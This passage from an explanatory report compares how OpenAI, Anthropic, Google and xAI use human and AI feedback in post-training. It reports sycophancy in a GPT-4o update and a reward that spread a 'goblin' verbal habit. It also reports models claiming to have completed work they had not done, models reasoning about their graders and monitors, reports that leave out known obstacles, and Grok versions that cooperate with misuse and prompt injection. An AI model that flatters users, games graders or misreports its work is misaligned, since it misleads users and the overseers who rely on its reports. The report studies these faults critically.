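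OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It chose the numbers, mainly because the signals from users were positive, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of data that the update had just turned into a reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up votes should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also depend on what users like in the short term. The testers' impressions were the only evidence without this bias, and OpenAI overruled them.

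Meta's engagement trials for its character models would also have favoured a model that people enjoyed too much. Real users are better judges than a reward model in most respects, but user tests can reveal only the faults that users object to.

### What OpenAI changed

In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but said it would explain such updates in future.

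By August 2025 OpenAI had also changed the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changing a system prompt is easy but has less effect than changing post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal to discourage the sycophancy that an earlier signal had encouraged.

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the test and the training both score sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT. Early measurements on real traffic are more persuasive. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.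 But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole reduction, and OpenAI's graders may miss subtler forms of sycophancy.

OpenAI extended the work to users in distress. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update and reported that answers falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common. Starting with GPT-5.1, its baseline safety evaluations also covered emotional reliance on ChatGPT and signs of delusion or mania, according to that model's card.

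In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI also proposed letting users choose from several personalities, arguing that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. One of the personalities it later offered was Nerdy, and training for it produced the second fault.

### A habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and staff were checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Most uses were metaphorical, and the increases didn't look alarming.

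After the launch of GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger rise in mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in answers to people who had selected the Nerdy personality. That personality's system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

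Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". To compare it with everything else, let N be the total number of responses and M the total number of mentions. The average number of mentions per response is then:

Nerdy: 0.667M / 0.025N = 26.7 · M/N

all other responses: 0.333M / 0.975N = 0.342 · M/N

Dividing the first by the second gives 78. A Nerdy response thus contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. (Rounding in the published percentages puts the true figure between about 76 and 80.)

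This ratio alone doesn't show that training contributed to the habit. The model was prompted to be whimsical, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI needed to know whether the rewards were also encouraging the habit.

### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores on average to the answers containing either word.

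The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was. OpenAI doesn't publish that size or the number of datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would have scored higher in about half the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with creatures ahead in 16, and chance would put them ahead in 16 or more only 1.3% of the time. That calculation assumes the datasets are independent, and it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because OpenAI picked this signal out of several after seeing the results. The pattern is still unlikely to be an accident, particularly because goblins also appeared most often with the same personality in real use.

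The bonus could have been small, because a small recurring advantage adds up over many updates. If an answer with a goblin scores 0.1 higher than an otherwise equal answer without one, and β is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the goblin by e², or about 7.4.

It is less clear why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". The grader may have rewarded the creatures themselves, or answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in general and scored higher for that reason. Reinforcement learning would have made the word "goblin" more common in either case, because an update makes every token of a high-scoring answer more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by replacing only the word "goblin" in an answer and scoring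 it again, but it does not report having done this.

### How the habit spread to other answers

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, where the Nerdy reward never applied. To see whether the habit was spreading to those responses, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

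OpenAI saw mentions of goblins grow by nearly the same proportion with the Nerdy prompt as without it. If both rates had grown fivefold, the Nerdy answers would still contain far more goblins, because they started from a much higher rate. A language model uses the same parameters in both settings. A change that added a fixed amount to the log-probability of "goblin" everywhere would produce roughly this pattern, because it would multiply a small probability by the same factor in each setting. The reward applied in one setting, but nothing in the training confined what the model learned to that setting.

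The second route was through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, and OpenAI describes a loop that can result. The reward encourages playful answers, some of which contain a distinctive word, so the model writes that word more often. Some of its answers then become SFT data, and training on them makes the model use the word even more. If developers choose these examples by their reward, as Meta did in rejection sampling, the examples will mention goblins more often than the model's answers normally do.

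OpenAI says that reusing model outputs in preference data can also spread a habit. This effect should be weaker under a method like DPO, which would teach the model to write "goblin" only if the word appeared more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and a search of its SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

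Staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblin habit at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt to suppress it. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt first in the GPT-4o case, because a prompt can be changed in hours. A prompt change leaves the faulty behaviour in the model, however, and users can bring the goblins back with the published command for removing the instruction.

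The SFT data may explain GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, though perhaps only partly. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning included the Nerdy reward before the company removed it. If it did, the model could have learned the habit from both sources, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### What kind of reward it was

OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" but never says what produced it. The signal may have come from a reward model trained on comparisons in which annotators or a language model chose the nerdier of two answers, or from an LLM judge given a description of the personality and asked how well an answer fitted it. OpenAI has experience with both. In 2024 it published a method called rule-based rewards, in which a prompted language model checks an answer against short written statements, for example to see whether a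 refusal is judgmental. The method combines the result with the score of an ordinary reward model.

The source of the reward signal affects what the case can show about preference tuning. If the signal came from a model trained on people's choices, the bias towards goblins may have started with the annotators, and the case would be an example of a bias passing from preference data to a finished product. If it came from a prompted judge, the bias came from a language model rather than from people. A developer can also correct a prompted judge more quickly than a reward model. The case is therefore good evidence that a narrow reward can have broad effects, but it isn't evidence of a problem with human preference data in particular. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, OpenAI names people as the source of the feedback.

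### People in the training data

OpenAI's system cards confirm that people still contribute to training but give few details about how. The GPT-5 card lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as part of the training data. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and for GPT-5.6 in 2026. The phrase could cover written examples, preference labels, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or ordinary conversations.

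For GPT-5, OpenAI also used feedback to train ChatGPT's router, which decides whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. The router learns continuously from real use, with signals that include how often people prefer the responses, when they switch models by hand, and measured correctness. A fault in these signals would send questions to the wrong model but wouldn't teach either model to flatter.

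OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer mentions users or trainers, and says only that the data was diverse and filtered. However, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate disclosure required by European law, states that interactions with ChatGPT and Codex may be used for training, subject to users' settings. It adds that OpenAI and its vendors create data for many tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. The summary doesn't mention preference labels or rewards, so it doesn't show how much of this human work consists of judging answers.

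The same document lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic training data for Astra. Two of these models are known to have had the goblin habit. OpenAI had begun filtering creature words by then, but filters can't remove habits that no one has noticed.

### Safe completions

The GPT-5 card also describes a change in how OpenAI trains for safety. Earlier models learned either to help as much as possible or to refuse, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the request. This approach works for openly malicious requests but not as well when the user's purpose is unclear. For example, a biology question might be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer with detailed steps.

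In the newer method, called safe completions, OpenAI judges the answer instead of the request and trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. Microsoft's gate for MAI-Thinking-1 has a similar structure, with quality counting only among answers that comply. OpenAI found GPT-5's reasoning model safer than the older o3, which had learned to refuse, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe, and its answers were much more helpful. OpenAI reports the same pattern in controlled experiments, which are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 also differ in other ways.

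The card's description doesn't specify who or what judges helpfulness, so the role of human preferences in safe completions is uncertain. OpenAI has kept the approach. It added stricter limits for users under 18 when post-training GPT-6 Astra, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on safe completions.

### Graders that can be fooled

OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward. Its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed work it had not done.

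OpenAI responded by giving GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. The tasks included coding without the necessary network access, searching with broken tools, and answering a question about a missing image. The share of deceptive answers fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with the GPT-5 model in coding, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images.

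These three tests closely match the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. The model recognized 53% of such questions, compared with 44% for o3.

OpenAI also relies on model graders for evaluation, and has sometimes checked them against people. Its grader for factual errors in ChatGPT answers agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. Staff who inspected the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Agreement with people is an imperfect standard for factual questions, because a careful model with web access may be right more often than they are.

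Grading against rubrics can also favor long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI therefore adjusts for length when scoring HealthBench, a rubric-graded test of medical answers. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for each 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 and the wordier GPT-5.5's from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether its training rewards include a similar adjustment.

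The Astra card credits some of the model's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't describe the new grading in that passage. It also says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. According to the card, the model sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and this became slightly more common during training, by amounts that varied between datasets. A model that reasons about its grader can deliberately look for the grader's weaknesses, whereas the GPT-4o and goblin faults required only a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

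OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes a section on "blocker deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes its headline finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader that gave higher marks to reports that sounded complete would likely produce this behavior, but the finding alone doesn't establish the cause.

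Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, goes further and argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's interpretation of mostly negative user reactions, made without access to the rewards. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded a milder version of the complaint. He said the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in the next releases.

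## Anthropic, Google and xAI: what closed labs disclose

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and publish little about how they train them. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it released two long papers on preference tuning in 2022. In the second, a model's judgements about harm replaced people's. For current models, the evidence is mostly short phrases in system cards and model cards, though some published test results show indirectly what the training achieved.

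### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Anthropic published its first detailed account of preference tuning, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in April 2022, soon after OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help with a task and picked the better answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

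The researchers used these choices to train a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI, they did not first do SFT on human-written answers.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A preference model trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the helpfulness model tended to score the more harmful answer higher, probably because that answer gave the user what they had asked for. Microsoft's reward model later had a similar problem with unsafe answers. Anthropic largely solved the problem by training on both datasets together, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the exact mixture.

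In the harm data, the workers kept choosing the worse answer, so their conversations became steadily more harmful. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly, but Bai and colleagues thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

Anthropic updated its preference models and policies "on a weekly cadence", using each new policy to collect fresh comparisons from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers judged the assistant significantly better after these updates. Because newer policies also had more data, Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with the dataset size held fixed, and the results also suggested that the updates improved the assistant. Meta later used a similar weekly cycle for Llama 2.

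### An early test for over-optimization

Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimization, several months before Gao and colleagues published their scaling laws. They split the comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. The first model supplied the reward, and the second only measured the result. Their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, so the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to that model. Larger preference models were more robust to over-optimization.

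This test doesn't need a "gold" model, but it can only detect errors that the two halves don't share. If the crowdworkers generally preferred long answers, both preference models would learn to reward length, and their scores would rise together.

For much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Suppose the scores of the initial policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting the answers by exp(r/β) raises the average score by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

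gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

A divergence of 2 nats therefore produces a gain of 2σ, and doubling that gain takes a divergence of 8 nats. The gain is in the preference model's score, so it can keep growing after the answers stop improving.

Anthropic's results on the "alignment tax" were more favorable than OpenAI's. Preference tuning lowered small models' scores on a range of standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before tuning when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given some. The disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because the seven tests that Anthropic averaged included only one of the four on which InstructGPT's scores fell. That test was HellaSwag, and the other three were translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

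Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result because the comparison may not represent real tasks.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Its developers disliked this behavior, which came from preference data in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

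In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests but explain its objections, "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". They instead used about ten principles written in plain English, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples of how to apply them.

The first stage produces data for SFT. It starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The researchers give this model prompts that crowdworkers wrote to elicit harmful answers. In one example, the prompt is a request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify what is harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. Next they ask it to rewrite the answer without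 the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.

The model can repeat this critique and revision several times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts, each paired with only its final revision. The new model learns to give the revised kind of answer on its first attempt. Critiquing a response before revising it reduced harm more than revising it directly.

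The second stage is RLHF with a different judge:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A language model receives the prompt, both answers and one principle, laid out as a multiple-choice question, and picks the answer that fits the principle better.
3. The researchers mix these AI-labelled pairs with human-labelled pairs about helpfulness and train one preference model on both.
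4. Reinforcement learning raises the fine-tuned model's score from that preference model.

The language model's judgements thus reach the policy through a scalar reward model, much as DeepSeek-V3's did in R1. In more recent recipes, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's, a model often grades the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's method took little compute to run because the judge labelled the pairs before reinforcement learning began. But if the developers changed a principle, they had to label the pairs again and retrain the preference model. That was still faster than collecting new human labels, which was one reason for the method.

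The preference model is trained on a mix of AI labels for harmful prompts and human labels for ordinary ones, but it outputs a single score for both. For a borderline prompt, such as a question about how a poison works, it has to infer from the text which standard matters more. Llama 2 instead used two separate reward models and an explicit rule to choose between their scores.

### Did the model's labels beat people's?

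Crowdworkers compared the resulting assistants. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the ones trained with constitutional AI less harmful than the ones trained on human labels of harm.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human judges with a model, however. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, from workers who rewarded evasiveness. For the new evaluation, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, a goal that only the constitutional models had been trained towards. New human labels under the same instruction might have worked as well. The experiment shows that a model working from short principles could replace human labels of harm, but not that it was a better judge than people with the same instructions.

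A separate test measured how well language models judge answers. The researchers wrote 217 difficult comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, and added them to 221 easier ones from earlier work. They compared language models' accuracy at picking the better answer in each pair with that of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The language models' accuracy improved with size, and letting the larger ones reason before choosing helped significantly. Averaging five rounds of reasoning helped a little more. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. Current frontier models are far more capable than any in that test, so the main doubt today is whether the principles cover what matters, more than whether a model can apply them.

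People were also more involved than the phrase "AI feedback" might suggest. Human comparisons had trained the helpful model that wrote and criticized the first answers, and also supplied the helpfulness half of the final preference data. Crowdworkers wrote many of the harmful prompts and judged the finished assistants. Researchers chose the principles in what Bai and colleagues call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that a wider group of people refine them in future.

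Anthropic argues that written principles are more transparent than human labels because anyone can read ten principles, while nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize their combined effect. The principles do show what the developer intended, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them, how the preference model generalizes from that model's verdicts, and how hard training optimizes the policy against the resulting score.

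### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic appears to have published nothing as detailed about how it tuned its 2026 models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, describes the training data as a mix of material from the open internet, datasets (some of them private) and synthetic data. The private datasets could include human comparisons and the synthetic data could include AI-labelled pairs, but these categories are too broad to confirm either. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article from the same month, lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

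The card for Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, has a section on crowd workers, which suggests that people still contribute to Anthropic's models in some way. But that section and the one on training data and process share a single page. The 2022 paper on the helpful and harmless assistant was more than 60 pages long, including several on what the workers did.

The June card also shows that some of a model's observed behaviour can come from outside its training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. If Fable declines a biology question that Mythos answers, preference tuning can't explain the difference. A safety test on a finished product may therefore measure the safeguards as much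 as the trained model. This problem also complicated Microsoft's comparison with Claude.

### Google's "human and critic feedback"

Google has confirmed for years that it uses human preferences, but it has given few details. In the 2023 paper on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that instruction tuning consisted of SFT and RLHF "using a reward model". It added that the people who created and labelled its data earned at least a local living wage. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in August 2025, lists "human preference and tool-use data" among the post-training data. The card also mentions new reinforcement-learning techniques for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but doesn't specify whether they use preferences.

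The most informative phrase is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), which lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. Because "critic" is paired with "human", it probably means a model that judges answers, rather than PPO's critic, which gives no feedback about what people want. The model could be a trained reward model, a GenRM or an LLM judge with a written policy, but Google doesn't specify which.

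The same card lists "human-preference data" as part of the post-training dataset. It also lists users' interactions with the model, subject to Google's privacy policy and users' settings, along with data from Google's own workforce and AI-generated data. Any of these could supply judgements about answers. Google doesn't say how many comparisons it uses, describe the annotators or explain how it combines human feedback with the critic's.

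Google's European summaries of training content for Gemini and the open-weight Gemma 4 mention human-preference data in the same words as the Gemini 3 Pro card. They confirm that Google still uses such data, but the wording is identical for both model families, so it doesn't show how their recipes differ.

The *Google Transparency Report*, an independent assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". The question covered several possible methods, including paying people to annotate data and generating it with models. One reason for the mark was that Google introduced its methods with "for example", which left open whether the list was complete.

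For Gemini 4, Google has expanded its safety reporting much more than its account of training. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long. Its section on model training, which appears under safety mitigations, takes up about one page.

### How much safety Gemini learns after SFT

Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team has published an experiment testing which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ran only SFT on Google's usual data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

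Google DeepMind's researchers tested the models in several ways:

- dilemmas in which a model could choose a misaligned action, with a check on whether it suspected a test
- harmful prompts, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful
- a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing script it was not allowed to edit
- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with automated graders looking for various behaviours

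The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results on these tests, though the researchers had expected them to differ. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and they plan to focus future safety work on SFT.

The finding is somewhat at odds with the Gemini 3 Pro card, where Google lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback as a safety measure. In two closely related models, all of the reinforcement learning combined seems to have changed little on the safety tests. Perhaps SFT had already taught most of what the feedback was meant to teach. In that case, the feedback might still matter by stopping other reinforcement learning, such as training on code, from eroding safe behaviour. Comparing the models before and after reinforcement learning can't show whether the stage did nothing or its parts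 cancelled out, but a production run without the preference rewards would.

Preferences may also have entered through the SFT data. Meta chose many of Llama 3's SFT examples with a reward model, and OpenAI's goblins spread partly because one model's answers became another's training examples. If Google's mixture contains answers written by earlier Gemini models or selected by a reward model, the SFT-only models have learned from past preference tuning. Google does not describe the mixture in enough detail to tell.

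The tests also didn't measure how much judges liked the models' ordinary chat answers, which is what preference tuning changed most in Tülu 3 and R1. The researchers advise against applying the result to other companies' models or assuming it will hold for later versions of Gemini. They also note that many of the problems their graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

### xAI: reasoning models as reward models

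xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been more specific about its judges. The announcement of a new version of its Grok chatbot, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), appeared on November 17, 2025. It describes large-scale reinforcement learning aimed at style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. These qualities have no verifiable reward, so xAI developed methods to "use frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models". The models evaluate answers and "iterate on" them without human involvement.

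An agentic judge can use tools, so it might look up a fact before scoring an answer, which the reward models in earlier recipes could not do. But xAI gives no example. It also doesn't say whether it trained these models on human preferences or only prompted them as LLM judges, or what it means by iterating. The judge might improve an answer that then becomes a training example, or it might only score successive attempts.

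From November 1 to 14, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model. Users preferred Grok 4.1 in 64.78% of them, equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on Text Arena's scale. On Text Arena itself, Grok 4.1 ranked first, 31 points ahead of the best model from another company, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two. The older Grok 4 ranked 33rd.

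These votes are better evidence than a model's ratings, particularly when models supplied the reward. They show that automated judging can accompany a large gain in human preference. Nemotron 3.5 Super, by contrast, improved on benchmarks but not in Arena votes. It is unclear whether the judges caused xAI's gain, because the company also worked on reducing factual errors and published no version trained with a different reward.

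### What the votes missed

Five months later, xAI published test results that suggest a different reading of the Grok 4.1 votes. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, reports an automated audit of three versions of Grok. A model acted out detailed scenarios designed to tempt Grok into particular kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each version showed the behaviour being tested for.

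| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperates with misuse in agentic tasks | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Cooperates when the system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.1, which users had preferred by a wide margin, was worse than Grok 4 on all four measures and validated delusions twice as often. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update similarly did well with users before its faults became clear. The evidence for a link with the reward is weaker for Grok, because the two versions differ in other ways, a model made the audit's judgements, and xAI does not give the number of scenarios, so a difference between 4% and 8% could come from a few cases. The result is still a good reason not to treat a blind preference test as a safety test.

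For Grok 4.20, xAI penalized such behaviour directly. An LLM judge rated the severity of any undesirable conduct, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. xAI applied this penalty both in scenarios built to provoke one kind of misconduct and more generally across several kinds of task.

If the deduction is too small, training still favours dishonest success over honest failure. Suppose a model earns 1 for completing a task and the judge subtracts 0.3 for a false statement made along the way. The dishonest success earns 0.7, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Microsoft's gate for unsafe answers avoids this problem. xAI does not publish the size of its penalties.

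xAI credits its work against sycophancy for Grok 4.20's lower rate of validating delusions, but other tests give a mixed picture. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. In another test, xAI took real conversations and added opposite beliefs to each, for example that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially within 35% of the pairs, hardly better than Grok 4's 36%. Training seems to have made the model firmer about facts without making it much less inclined to match a user's opinions.

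### From chat to agentic tasks

The Grok 4.20 card also includes rare information about how well safety training in chat carries over to other settings. To train refusals, xAI first ran SFT on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests.

The training worked almost perfectly in chat. On several thousand prohibited requests in six languages, the rate of harmful assistance rounded to 0%, and it rose only to 1% when users added text designed to get around the refusals. But on AgentHarm, a public test that asks a model to carry out explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment, Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time even without such text. In a separate test of tool use, attackers who planted instructions in the material the model was using succeeded 33% of the time.

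A model that has learned to recognize harmful chat prompts may recognize a request for a fraudulent email, but not the same aim when it is spread over several tool calls to find a target, write the email and send it. The agentic task looks less like an ordinary harmful prompt. That would explain the gap, though xAI doesn't disclose how many agentic tasks its refusal training included.

The two tests also cover different subjects and count violations differently, and the chat test is xAI's own, so it may resemble the training more closely. In the automated audit, where one tool produced both kinds of scenario, the gap was far smaller, with 14% cooperation in chat and 18% in agentic tasks. The refusal training was also not preference tuning in the strict sense, since the card gives no indication that its rewards came from comparisons. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer how a model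 will behave in agentic tasks from how it behaves in chat.

The audit also found that Grok 4.20 cooperates more than its predecessors when the system prompt encourages misuse. xAI attributes this to the model following system prompts better. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore undo earlier gains in resisting misuse.

### Later Grok models

The Grok 4.20 card summarizes post-training as SFT and "reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals". This was more than xAI had told Stanford CRFM, whose transparency report on the company records no information about how it acquired training data. After xAI became part of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* repeated the phrase about human and synthetic signals. "Synthetic" presumably covers judgements by models. "Human" could mean comparisons by paid annotators, users' ratings or something else. The phrase doesn't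 indicate the balance between human and synthetic signals.

Other descriptions suggest that the emphasis has moved towards technical work. xAI's announcement of Grok 4.5 describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks, centred on multi-step software engineering, with "automated and model-based grading", neither of which refers to people. Cursor, the coding-software company that trained the newer Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, reports a longer reinforcement-learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Human preference may make up a shrinking share of such runs, but it could equally have kept its own stage while the rest of training grew.

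The table sets Anthropic's 2022 account beside the most informative recent wording from each company.

| Lab | Document | Stated about feedback or data | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | *Constitutional AI*, December 2022 | Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harm, one preference model for both | Whether new human labels would have done as well |
| Anthropic, 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Public, private and synthetic training data | How much of the data is human or AI judgement |
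| Google | Gemini 3 Pro model card, November 2025 | "Human-preference data" and "human and critic feedback" | What the critic is, who the annotators are, and how much each contributes |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 model card, 2026 | "Human and synthetic reward signals" | The source of the human signals and their weight against model graders |

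## Recipes that shrink preference tuning or leave it out

Almost every finished model described so far went through preference tuning. Some developers now run it for only a few dozen steps or skip it, and a serious argument supports doing so.

### The case for dropping the stage

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) writes that preference tuning is "often skipped entirely" in reasoning and agent work with verifiable rewards. Verma argues that a verifiable reward is cheap, needs no annotators and is harder to game than a learned reward model. Where a verifiable reward exists, adding a learned one raises the cost and gives the policy errors to exploit.

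Reinforcement learning also takes up a growing share of computing. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute. By that estimate, post-training rose from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

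Most of that growth probably went to long technical tasks. Lambert also shows a Microsoft chart of a million training attempts from one day. The median instruction-following attempt took 2 minutes, and the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes. If a run had equal numbers of the two types, and every attempt took the median time for its type, instruction following would account for about 2% of the generation time.

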